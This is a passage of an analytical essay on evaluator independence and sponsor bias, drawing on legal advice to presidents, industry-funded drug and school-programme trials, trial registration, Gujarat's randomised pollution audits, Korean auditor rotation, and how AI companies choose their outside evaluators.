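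*War Counsel*, an article in Reason, accused Obama of preferring advice that suited a course he had already chosen. The sequence of events gives this some support. The administration relied heavily on the Office of Legal Counsel's 1 April opinion that the president could begin the operation without Congress, and departed from the usual procedure only when the office gave an unwelcome answer. But the sequence would have been the same if Obama had sincerely found Koh's argument better, and the public record does not show when he made up his mind.

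Morrison, a law professor who had served in government, was cautious about the press reports and accepted that the president has the constitutional power to overrule the office, but he objected to the incentives this creates. Lawyers in other departments may properly look for the best defence of their client's preferred policy. If presidents often choose such arguments over the office's best reading of the law, the office will start tilting its own advice to stay relevant. Outsiders will then assume that a president cites the office only because it agreed, and they will discount its favourable opinions as they would a rating from an agency hired by the company it rates.

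Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, also law professors, think the office's job is to supply a legal justification for the president's important policies. They call it the "Keeper of the Presidential Fig Leaf", and if it refuses, they would treat it as "just another adviser". Morrison replies that an office whose role was merely to approve would not have behaved as it did under George W. Bush. Senior Justice Department officials refused to certify a surveillance programme that they thought illegal, and the White House threatened to go ahead anyway. Almost all of the department's leaders prepared to resign, and the White House agreed to changes.

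Bruce Ackerman, another law professor, doubted that the office could be trusted and proposed a tribunal of nine judges with staggered 12-year terms. He later clarified that the president could still reject its decisions. Morrison argues that the tribunal would then have no more power than the existing office and less tradition behind it. He would rather have presidents require any competing legal view in writing before adopting it, and have the attorney general defend the office's position to the president in person.

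He expected public criticism to be the main restraint. The criticism was loud but did not stop the campaign, and Congress neither authorised it nor cut off its funding.

### Choosing among honest advisers

Advisers often disagree in good faith, and somebody has to choose between them. An elected minister has a better claim to make that choice than the adviser who happened to answer first. Requiring ministers to follow one official adviser would also give that adviser's mistakes great influence over policy.

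This defence is stronger for policy than for law. Voters can judge a minister who thinks a programme worthwhile despite a discouraging evaluation. A president who picks the more permissive reading of a law decides the limits of presidential power, and courts have rarely been willing to rule on the War Powers Resolution. Still, Obama chose between serious readings of a word that the resolution does not define, knew both sides' views, and had an official defend the choice in public. The Australian ministers who approved Robodebt cannot use the same defence for their collective decision, because the proposal before them did not mention the legal objection.

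Reviews also sometimes reject the policy that prompted them. In 2007 Gordon Brown's British government asked its Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs to reconsider the classification of cannabis, and Brown made clear he wanted it moved from class C to the more serious class B. In 2008 the council recommended keeping it in class C. The government published the advice, said it was overruling the council, and moved cannabis to class B.

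The council's independence did not change the decision, but everyone could see that the experts had not endorsed it. Because ministers defended the policy as their own judgment, they met the standard the Science and Technology Committee had set two years earlier.

Unfavourable findings are not rare among published reports. The LSE GV314 Group classed only 54 per cent of the reports it collected as positive about the policy they evaluated, and 52 per cent of those written by university academics alone. It could collect only reports that departments had put online, so the true share of unfavourable findings may well be higher.

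## Program and drug evaluations paid for by interested parties

Academics who evaluate policies for a government can report how often officials asked them to change a draft, but not how much those requests changed the findings. Bias is easier to measure in studies of school programmes and medicines, because the company that sells a product and independent researchers often test the same product. If the company's studies consistently find larger benefits, the difference between the two averages measures the bias, as long as nothing else explains it.

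Researchers usually express a benefit as an effect size, the same measure that Murrie and colleagues used for the gap between opposing experts. With an effect size of 0.2, the average pupil on a programme does better than about 58 per cent of pupils without it.

### School programmes tested by their sellers

Low-achieving US schools with disadvantaged pupils can get federal improvement money only if they choose programmes that have done well in rigorous tests. Many of these tests appear in the What Works Clearinghouse, an archive that the US Department of Education launched in 2002. It accepts only studies that meet its standards.

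Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, compared reading and mathematics studies from the archive. The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research* reports that, in a 2019 draft, independent researchers had carried out 96 of the studies and the other 73 were developer studies. A study counted as a developer study if an inventor, distributor or employee had taken part or the developer had hired an outside researcher.

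In the draft, the developer studies found benefits 70 per cent larger on average. Some of that gap could have come from other differences between the studies, such as the kinds of programme developers test. Personal tutoring helps pupils more than a new curriculum for the whole class, younger children improve more than older ones, and small studies tend to report larger gains than big ones. The gap persisted when Wolf compared studies that were similar in these ways.

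Wolf and colleagues compared developers' studies with independent studies of the 18 programmes that had both. In their draft, the developers' results were 80 per cent larger. The published analysis, which also allowed for differences between the studies, found them 70 per cent larger. At that rate, a programme with an effect of 0.10 in independent studies would show about 0.17 in its developer's. A school might then choose it over a better programme that had scored 0.15 in independent studies.

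One co-author, Robert Slavin, was himself a developer who created the primary school programme *Success for All* with Nancy Madden, according to its entry in Blueprints, a registry of tested programmes. The finding reflects badly on developers in general, though a developer whose programme had already done well in outside tests might gain from stricter rules.

### The same pills with and without the maker's money

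Companies fund most drug trials, and their trials report positive results much more often than others do. In an analysis led by Florence Bourgeois, 85 per cent of industry-funded trials reported positive outcomes, compared with 50 per cent of government-funded ones, according to Scientific American's *Industry-sponsored drug trials more likely to report positive results*. But the industry-funded trials tended to come later in a drug's development, after many drugs had already failed.

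The standard summary of this research is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues. It covers literature up to 2015 and combines 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as the others to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The estimate for side effects was based on only four papers and was too imprecise to be useful.

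Lundh and colleagues also looked for the usual signs of a badly run trial, such as predictable assignment of patients to treatments or many patients dropping out. Sponsored studies were no worse on these, and they did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the sponsors' advantage came from biases that the standard checks miss. Those checks examine one published trial at a time, so they cannot detect unpublished trials.

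*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials* found a similar pattern in 409 industry-sponsored trials from 2019 to 2022. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Both shares are probably higher than in less-cited trials, since doctors are more likely to cite a study of a treatment that worked.

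None of this settles whether sponsors distort results or simply back better drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, separated the two by comparing trials of exactly the same pair of treatments. She used antidepressants and antipsychotics, and counted a drug as sponsored if its maker had funded the trial, employed one of the authors or had declared financial ties with them. For the antidepressant paroxetine, the share of patients whose depression scores fell by at least half was:

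| | On paroxetine | On a placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paroxetine's maker involved | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Paroxetine's maker not involved | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

Across 509 published trials, a drug appeared 49 per cent more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its maker was involved. It was also 28 percentage points more likely to come out best, from a baseline of 39 per cent. The gap in effectiveness was largest, at 83 per cent, when Oostrom used only industry-funded trials, in which different companies backed different drugs. For example, Wyeth's Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone had paid for, and in one of the three with other funding.

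Readers may discount such results. Oostrom cites evidence that doctors trust a trial less if a drug company funded it, but nobody has shown that they take the sponsor into account when prescribing. She roughly estimates that properly discounting sponsored trials would be associated with 10 per cent fewer approvals of psychiatric drugs and 8 to 18 per cent fewer prescriptions. Schools are in a worse position because education studies do not always disclose funding from a program's developer, and Wolf often had to contact the researchers to find out.

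### Where the extra benefit comes from

Sponsors can choose a weak drug for comparison. Oostrom found that companies tended to test their drugs against worse competitors than other funders did. Her comparison of identical pairs removes this advantage, but raw comparisons do not. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* covers 192 head-to-head trials of statins, a family of cholesterol drugs. Forty-nine per cent of the articles favoured the drug under test, 15 per cent favoured the comparison drug and the rest found them about equal. Ninety-five of the articles declared industry funding, but only 20 of those explained the sponsor's role.

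The choice of patients can matter as much. A 1996 analysis done without drug company money found that the herbal remedy St John's wort worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then backed a trial in which the herb failed against major depression. Critics objected that even the herb's strongest supporters had never claimed it worked for such patients.

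In education, the developer of a programme can also write the test used to evaluate it. Suppose a vocabulary programme teaches 50 words and then tests pupils on those 50, which the comparison group never studied. The programme will appear to work very well even if its pupils read no better. Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021) summarises a review of 645 studies in which Alan Cheung and Slavin found that effects were about twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent tests. Effects were also roughly twice as large in small trials as in large ones.

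Schools usually want better reading in general, and gains on a developer's tailored test often fail to appear in the tests that all pupils take each spring, though the tailored test can fairly be said to measure what the programme taught more precisely. Slavin explained on HuffPost that Evidence for ESSA, his team's website of programme ratings, leaves out tests made by developers or researchers because they greatly overstate effects.

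*The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes*, a 2026 working paper on 197 reading studies in low- and middle-income countries, found that a gain of one word read per minute could equal a standardised effect size anywhere from 0.03 to 0.55. Some of the gap between the effects reported in developers' studies and in other people's may therefore come from how effect sizes are standardised, rather than from the developers' stake in the results.

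The developer can also influence who takes the test. Timothy Shanahan, a reading specialist, recalled a study that dropped struggling pupils from the programme group if they didn't finish, but kept the low scores of struggling pupils in the comparison group.

Developers can also suppress disappointing results. An independent researcher with a government or foundation grant has to submit a report even if the programme failed, whereas a developer can label a failed trial a "pilot" and leave it unpublished. Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers do withhold such results. The contrast is sharpest with studies commissioned by the US government, which, as Jacob points out in *A framework for learning from null results*, are published whatever the outcome.

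Oostrom tried to work out how much of the drug companies' advantage comes from suppressing trial results. Including the 77 unpublished trials she had results for, once each, reduced the advantage by about 20 per cent, but many more trials were missing. Of 163 relevant antidepressant trials that companies and others had registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23 per cent had results in her data. On that basis, about four trials took place for every one she could see.

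She then assumed that the missing trials resembled the 77. If only the unpublished trials she had found each represented four trials, the gap would shrink by about half; if every trial in her data did, it would shrink by about 90 per cent. She calls this a back-of-the-envelope exercise, and its margins of error are wide. But a company that runs four trials and publishes the best is doing what Gelbach's litigant does with soil experts, even if every trial is honest.

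The differences in trial design that she could observe (dose, length, and patients' age, sex and severity of illness) accounted for about 4 per cent of the gap, though the range of uncertainty runs up to 45 per cent. Her data also omit some features, such as how closely staff monitored the patients.

Studies that were never written up are hard to find. In *Characterizing the File Drawer*, Bergman and Chowanajin (2026) combined 82 randomised trials of text messages, calls and apps that encourage parents to help with their children's education. They searched trial registries, funders' records and research labs for studies that nobody had written up, and noted how many people had taken part in each. They used the sample sizes to estimate how much a significant result raises the chance that a researcher writes a study up.

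A sponsor can also get a favourable conclusion from an unhelpful result. In Lundh and colleagues' review, industry-sponsored studies were 0.83 times as likely as independent ones to have conclusions that agreed with their results. If 90 of 100 independent studies had conclusions that matched their results, about 75 of 100 sponsored studies would.

The last route is the choice of evaluator. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* examined 195 drug trials published in 2013 and found that the lead researchers in 68 per cent of them had financial ties to the industry. Of the individual lead researchers, 39 per cent had been paid for advice or consulting. A company doesn't need to press anyone if it can pick a researcher it already knows, as a lawyer picks an expert based on past testimony.

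The added effect of the sponsor's choice of analysts is less clear. Among the most-cited trials, results favoured the sponsor in 93 per cent of those whose analysts all worked for the industry and 87 per cent of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The sponsor had probably chosen many of the outside analysts too.

### Whether developers simply do it better

Crime prevention has the same pattern as education. Anthony Petrosino and Haluk Soydan reported in 2005 that programmes to reduce reoffending had large effects when their designers tested them and none when outsiders did. The criminologist Manuel Eisner set out two explanations in 2009. On the "cynical view", developers' financial interests, reputations and hopes bias the results. On the "high fidelity view", the results are accurate because developers train staff properly and make sure they follow the programme.

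His critics added two possibilities. Developers may seek out places where the local partners are competent, so the programme gets a better trial than it would elsewhere. Or the independent evaluators may be the biased ones, inclined to find that nothing works.

How a programme is delivered clearly affects its results. RISE Programme's *Considering construct validity* describes a trial in Uganda in which the same researchers tested two versions of a literacy programme in the same area, with the second changed as little as possible to make it cheaper. Compared with the 50 education interventions in a review, the full version ranked first and the cheaper one second from last. The choice of evaluator cannot explain that difference, and a developer who insists on the full version may well get better results without biasing the evaluation.

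But a programme can fail to repeat an early success even with its developer's help. The reading programme CRISS had done well in an early study. The US education department's research arm then paid for a much larger trial in 38 schools with 2,338 fifth-grade pupils, using an independent reading test. The developer trained and supported the teachers throughout, but the early result did not hold up, according to the website Straight Talk on Evidence. The test and the size of the study had also changed, so this case is only suggestive.

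The drug trials are better evidence for the cynical view. Paroxetine is the same drug whoever pays for the trial, and the gap Oostrom found remained when she compared trials that used the same dose. Drug companies may still monitor patients more closely or persuade more of them to keep taking the tablets, but that would not explain why sponsored trials were more likely to be published if their results were good. The link between good results and publication was much weaker for drugs without a sponsor.

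For school programmes, comparisons within the same programme rule out the explanation that developers merely test better products. These comparisons cannot separate better delivery from bias, and both probably contribute. The distinction may matter less to a school than to a scientist, because if a programme works only when its inventor supervises the teachers, the inventor's figure is accurate but still misleads a school that must run the programme alone.

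### What evaluators say about pressure

Surveys of evaluators describe how a client can influence a report. Morris and Clark (2013), in *You Want Me to Do WHAT?*, sent a survey to a random sample of more than 2,500 members of the American Evaluation Association. Of those who replied, 42 per cent said they had been pressured to misrepresent findings, usually to make them look more positive or less negative, and 70 per cent of that group had been pressured more than once. Respondents thought that in nearly 40 per cent of cases the person applying the pressure knew what they were asking for.

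Only 37 per cent of the sample replied. If none of the others had ever come under pressure, the share for the whole sample would be about 16 per cent, and if all of them had, it would be 79 per cent. Both extremes are unlikely, but evaluators who had come under pressure may have been more willing to reply.

The respondents believed that the pressure led to misrepresentation in 16 per cent of cases. Evaluators have every reason to remember standing firm. Academics in the LSE GV314 Group's survey, for example, said they had changed wording but not substance. Satisfaction was lowest where somebody had changed the report without the evaluator's consent.

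Pleger and Sager (2016), in *Don't tell me cause it hurts*, found that about half of the Swiss evaluation society members who answered their survey had experienced pressure, 90 per cent of them more than once. Sixty per cent, presumably of the pressured group, had been asked to distort the content of their results. Pressure was more common in evaluations that judged a finished programme than in those meant to improve one still under way.

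*Are Some Countries More Prone to Pressure Evaluators than Others?* (2017), by Pleger, Sager and colleagues, compared surveys of evaluators in the US, the UK, Germany and Switzerland and found that the main source of pressure in all four was the person who had commissioned the evaluation. In Germany, 49 per cent of the evaluators who had been pressured had experienced it more than once, a lower share than in the US or Switzerland. Researchers ran the surveys separately, so differences between countries may reflect who replied as much as how clients behave.

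Evaluators and clients may disagree about whether a requested change to a report is pressure or a correction. Pleger and Sager acknowledge in Social Science Space's *Prone to Pressure* (2016) that the word "pressure" is subjective and that almost all the research takes the evaluators' side. A client who points out a factual error improves the report, and *How to Manage Pressure to Change Reports* (2019) argues that evaluators should be as open to criticism as anyone else.

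Schmidli, Pleger and Hadorn (2023), in *Don't you forget about me*, asked clients about their attempts to influence evaluations. They judge an attempt by whether the client is aware of it, whether it lowers the quality of the evaluation, and whether it breaks scientific standards. The more of these are true, the more destructive they consider the influence. Experienced American clients, and those who knew the profession's standards, were more likely to report constructive influence, while clients who were dissatisfied with an evaluation were more likely to report destructive influence.

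These findings are tentative because the researchers wrote to more than 55,000 addresses and received 62 usable replies. Clients may also pressure evaluators without noticing, since an earlier Swiss survey found that they were often unaware that evaluators felt under pressure to change results.

Aid agencies and international organisations ought to be a good place to measure the effect, since they often commission evaluations of their own projects. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development made independence central to its 2010 standards for development evaluation. But the evidence is mostly argument. *Things you Wanted to Know about Bias in Evaluations* (2016) contends that the incentives of policymakers and evaluators make false positives all too likely, and that statistical methods offer less protection than people think. It does not estimate the size of the bias, whereas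 Wolf and Oostrom do.

### Registering the trial in advance

An obvious remedy for hidden trials and selectively chosen outcomes is to make sponsors announce their trials and outcomes beforehand. A researcher who registers a trial publishes its existence, design and primary outcome, which is the main result used to judge the treatment. Readers can then look for trials whose results were never reported and for outcomes that changed along the way.

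Measuring more outcomes in a trial raises the chance of a favourable result, just as consulting more engineers does for a homeowner. If a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing significantly beneficial on any one outcome, the chance that it will appear so on at least one of 20 independent outcomes is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 per cent. A researcher who can choose the primary outcome after seeing the results can therefore often report a success.

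Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials that the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded to test drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. None of the trials published before 2000 had been listed on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, but all the later ones had.

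| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 30 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 | 2 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Compared the treatment with a placebo | 60% | 64% |

Some innocent explanations for the drop from 57 per cent to 8 per cent fail. About the same share of earlier and later trials used a placebo, so the later treatments did not face tougher comparisons. Researchers did not hide the early failures, since nearly all trials of this size get published. A shortage of promising new drugs would not explain the drop either, because almost all the treatments already had regulatory approval.

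Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, about half of the 25 might have reported a success, close to the rate before 2000. This is the best evidence that registration mattered.

Ordinary heart care also improved, so a new treatment had less room to improve on it. The institute took a direct part in nearly 80 per cent of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the early ones. Kaplan and Irvin say their data cannot prove that registration caused the drop.

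Their list of trials suggests a further reason for caution. By a rough count, 16 of the 30 early trials measured an indirect sign of health, such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. It is easier to lower someone's blood pressure than to prevent a death. But among the trials that measured deaths, heart attacks or similar events, the share finding a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21, so the difference in measures cannot fully explain the decline.

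Eighteen of the 25 later trials had begun before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public. Registration could have stopped those researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it could not have shaped their original plans.

Industry had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, and all but two of those found no benefit. Company money therefore did not lead to mostly favourable results in these trials, which a government body oversaw and registered. Control over the design and publication may matter more than the source of the funds. That is encouraging because company funding would be expensive to replace. Companies pay for an estimated 70 per cent of clinical trials, and a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average.

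Oostrom's results also support registration. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that were not registered before enrolling patients. The advantage of a sponsored drug was significantly smaller after that date. It was also smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones, though this evidence is weaker. Reporting habits were changing at the same time, and only 12 per cent of the drug arms in her data came from registered trials. A 2026 study of fertility treatments, *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology*, adds little. The share of trials with no significant result rose from 60 per cent in 2010–2015 to 75 per cent in 2021–2025, but the first figure comes from five trials.

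Audiences can learn from registration that a trial took place, but not its results, so a 2007 US law also requires many trials to report them, with full compliance due from 2017. Oostrom cites estimates from 2020 that fewer than half complied, and the government had not yet fined anyone.

Education has been slower to adopt study registries. The Society for Research on Educational Effectiveness opened one in 2018, and Wolf and colleagues want evaluators to use it routinely. Conditions are harder to control in schools than in clinics, and researchers often have good reason to adjust a programme halfway through, such as a timetable change or a problem with the teachers. A registry can accommodate this if researchers record each change when they make it, before they know the results.

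## Taking the choice of auditor away from the audited company

Registering a trial makes it harder for a sponsor to hide the result, but the sponsor still picks the researchers. A stronger remedy is to have someone else choose them. Economists tested this approach in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution.

### How factories bought clean audits

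Gujarat's High Court created the audit scheme in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Factories likely to cause heavy pollution had to hire an audit firm every year. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

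The scheme had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

Audits were so cheap that many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, although doing the work properly at a textile factory, the most common kind in their study, cost about 40,000. Auditors and factories both told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees.

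The regulator distrusted the reports so much that it barely looked at them. As a result, it was not misled by the false reports, but it also learned nothing from the true ones.

### What the experiment changed

The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 factories that had to have such audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 factories to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

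Each factory under the new rules had to accept an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central fund, not the factory, paid the auditor 45,000 rupees whatever the auditor reported. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges did not audit factories of this type, so they were not competing for the work.

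In the first year the auditors knew about these re-checks, but the researchers attached no reward or penalty to them. In the second year they tied the fee to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of those factories, without warning the auditors, to find out how inaccurate reports were under the old rules. They could then compare an auditor's reading with an independent one of the same pollutant, taken from the same outlet at about the same time. About six months after the last audits, they also measured pollution at factories in both groups.

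Pollution varies from day to day, so two honest readings will differ, but the second should be higher about as often as it is lower. Factories knew the audit date in advance, so they could have run their cleaning equipment that day and switched it off afterwards. That might explain part of the gap between audits and surprise re-checks, but auditors made appointments under both the old and new rules, so it cannot easily explain why the gap shrank under the new ones.

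### Reported and actual pollution

The legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in chimney smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported 93 per cent of factories as within the limit, and 73 per cent as just within it, at 75 to 100 per cent of the permitted level. The re-checks found that 59 per cent were over the limit.

The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit but the re-checks did not, so factories cleaning up only as much as they must does not explain the clustering. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to put it just below the limit, where it passes without looking suspiciously clean. The re-checks also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported, as one would expect if some auditors wrote down a standard figure without measuring.

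| | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| **All pollutants: readings within the legal limit** | | |
| Factory chose the auditor | 85% | 56% |
| Researchers assigned the auditor | 67% | 62% |
| **Particulates: readings just within the limit** | | |
| Factory chose the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Researchers assigned the auditor | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, 29 per cent of readings wrongly showed a factory to be within the limit. The new rules cut that share by about 80 per cent, although the particulate figures show that some auditors were still skewing their reports in the factories' favour.

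Nine of the audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once in 2009, and 15 did in 2010. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a factory the researchers had assigned to it than at one that had hired it. The firms had been catering to their clients, and largely stopped when the client no longer chose or paid them and someone was checking their work, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

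Factories under the new rules also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group. J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, puts the cut at 28 per cent in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the cut was in water pollution, and the dirtiest factories accounted for nearly all of the total. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

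The regulator's penalties explain this pattern, because a factory moderately over the limit risked little from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

The average fall in pollution depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings were genuine, because those factories had a record of violations and their other samples were also bad.

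The new rules did not stop factories from withholding reports. In 2009 about 30 per cent of the factories with assigned auditors filed no report, compared with 26 per cent of the others. Some had closed or believed the scheme did not apply to them, but the researchers suspected that some of the worst polluters were avoiding scrutiny.

### Why nobody knows which part did the work

The researchers changed all four parts at once, so they showed that the package worked but not which parts were necessary. Testing every combination would have split the factories into 16 groups of about 30, too few per group to measure the effects reliably.

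They also doubted that each part would work on its own. If they had assigned auditors at random but left the fee to bargaining, it might not have covered the cost of the measurements. If they had only added re-checks, auditors might have become more careful, but a reputation for leniency would still have attracted clients.

Higher pay alone was even less promising. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees above the usual price, but taking real measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not taking them. So on average, an auditor interested only in money would have kept the increase and gone on inventing figures unless he feared being caught. Auditors could also have passed some of the extra money back to the factory.

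The bonus for accuracy began a year after the other changes. During that first year, reported pollution at the factories with assigned auditors drifted down, probably because the factories were cleaning up. When the bonus began, reported pollution at these factories jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no jump at the other factories. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but the researchers did not randomise it, so something else that changed for the assigned group at the same time could have caused the jump. The bonus cannot have been essential, because assigned auditors were already reporting more pollution from the start of the first year.

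Weaker evidence suggests that the re-checks also mattered. Near the end of the experiment, audit firms that had recently had a factory re-checked reported more accurately at factories still under the old rules, perhaps because they realised those factories could be checked too.

Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth about $7,300. They called the figures far from definitive, partly because the only cleanup spending they counted was on new equipment.

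### From an experiment to a rule

Gujarat's regulator adopted the main ideas. According to J-PAL, a computer system has assigned auditors at random across the state since March 2015, so neither auditors nor officials can influence who audits a factory. Factories pay a fixed fee. J-PAL's press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the new guidelines require somebody to double-check the auditors' work. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, from 3ie, which helped to fund the research, says the findings also informed national discussions in India.

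These accounts come from organisations with a stake in the study's success, and they describe the new rules without comparing later audits with later re-checks. The researchers had warned that the effect might fade, for example if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that also require random assignment. But the auditor's duties in those rules include audits assigned by the "project proponent", the business under audit. This may refer only to audits that a business orders voluntarily, but a broad reading would let the business choose its auditor again. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article on the Indian legal website Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in transparency and in who holds authority could undermine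 the auditors' credibility.

### Making companies keep or change their auditors

Financial regulators have also tried a milder intervention, letting companies choose their auditors but controlling how long they keep them. South Korea has set both a minimum and a maximum. From 2000, companies on its main stock exchange had to keep the same audit firm for three years at a time. From 2006, they had to change firms after two such terms, or six years. The six-year limit was unpopular, and in 2009 parliament voted to drop it from 2011.

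These rules make opinion shopping hard to detect, because keeping or replacing an auditor is not evidence of shopping when the rules require it. *To Hide Behind the Mask of Mandates* (2025), a study of Korean companies from 2000 to 2009, addresses this problem by adapting Lennox's method. It estimates, from companies that were free to choose their auditor, whether a restricted company would have been more likely to get a clean report from its existing auditor or a new one. If the rule gave the company the more lenient of the two, the study counts it as a "disguised" opinion shopper.

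Companies in this group that had to keep their auditor received cleaner reports than other companies, but they also had more accounting irregularities and more profit that depended on managers' discretion. Once they were free to choose, they were more likely to rehire the same firm, which the study interprets as a reward for leniency. Companies that had to change auditors gained nothing, even when the prediction favoured a change. This is some evidence against critics' fear that rotation would disguise opinion shopping.

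"Shopping" is a strong word for a company that kept an auditor it liked because a rule required it to. Some of these companies may have chosen a lenient firm at the start of the three years, when they were free to, but others may have been lucky. The quality findings are still a warning, because the rule protects lenient auditors from dismissal as well as strict ones.

Lee and colleagues (2024) studied the same Korean rules and found that compulsory retention reduced opinion shopping and rotation increased it. They compared whole periods and types of engagement, while the 2025 study compared companies under the same rule. Retention could reduce shopping overall and still suit companies that already had a lenient auditor, but the two studies' results for rotation are harder to reconcile.

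The evidence on audit quality is just as mixed. Bae and colleagues, cited in the 2025 study, found that Korean companies reported less questionable profit and received more critical opinions when they had to keep their auditors. Kwon and colleagues found that compulsory rotation raised Korean audit fees without improving quality. Research in the Netherlands and India found that audits were worse in an auditor's early years with a client, while the auditor was still learning the business. For the same reason, Duflo and colleagues thought assignments of more than a year might suit financial audits better than the annual assignments used in Gujarat.

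Gujarat's experience also suggests that rotating auditors is not enough alone. Its factories already had to change audit firms after three years, but they chose the next firm themselves, and nobody checked its readings.

### Who chooses the evaluators of AI companies

Companies that develop the most capable AI models sometimes let outsiders test the models for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. These companies have most of the powers that Gujarat's factories had, and some that the factories lacked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies usually grant access to confidential information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A company can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. A company that expects an answer it dislikes could therefore choose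 another evaluator, narrow the question or keep the result private.

Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits, in which independent experts would use confidential information to check a company's claims about safety and security. They recommend standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait before starting the new job. Auditors could define their own tests, and companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

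Standard terms would make it harder for a company to find an evaluator who will accept a narrower scope or more secrecy. They would not stop a company from picking an evaluator whose methods or opinions it already likes. Auditors would also still want to be hired again, which is why Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. Brundage's many co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models. These co-authors know the problem at first hand, but their organisations may also gain from a larger market for audits.

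Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Audit Cards* that a standard form accompany an evaluation. The form would describe the evaluators, what they tested and how, their access and resources, and who reviewed the work. Under "integrity", it would state how the company or other client selected the evaluators and who paid them.

They scored 20 reports on advanced AI models from 2023 to 2025 for how fully they gave this information, on a scale from 0 to 2. Integrity had the lowest average of any item, at 0.15, because 17 reports scored zero. Some were developers' own reports, which may have had no outside evaluator to describe, but the seven from METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Safety Institute all scored zero. The scores measure only what the reports disclosed, so they are not evidence that anyone chose badly.

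An audit card would help readers discount an evaluation by listing who chose the evaluator. It would not reveal evaluations that the company never allowed to be published, because there would be no report to attach the card to.

### Evaluators who depend on the company for access

An AI evaluator that takes no money from a company may still need its cooperation. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) that evaluators need access to models, computing power, funding and lasting agreements, and that the companies under evaluation or institutions in a few rich countries control most of these. An evaluator can be free to publish this year and still lose its access next year. Adan and colleagues cite Meredith Whittaker's argument that such dependence can pressure researchers even when nobody censors them.

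Their evidence is about a related problem. In 12 African evaluation projects, researchers who designed the tests but did not control the resources for running them had partial independence at most. The sample is small and covers projects with unusually little money and computing power, so it does not show how independent a well-funded evaluator in California would be.

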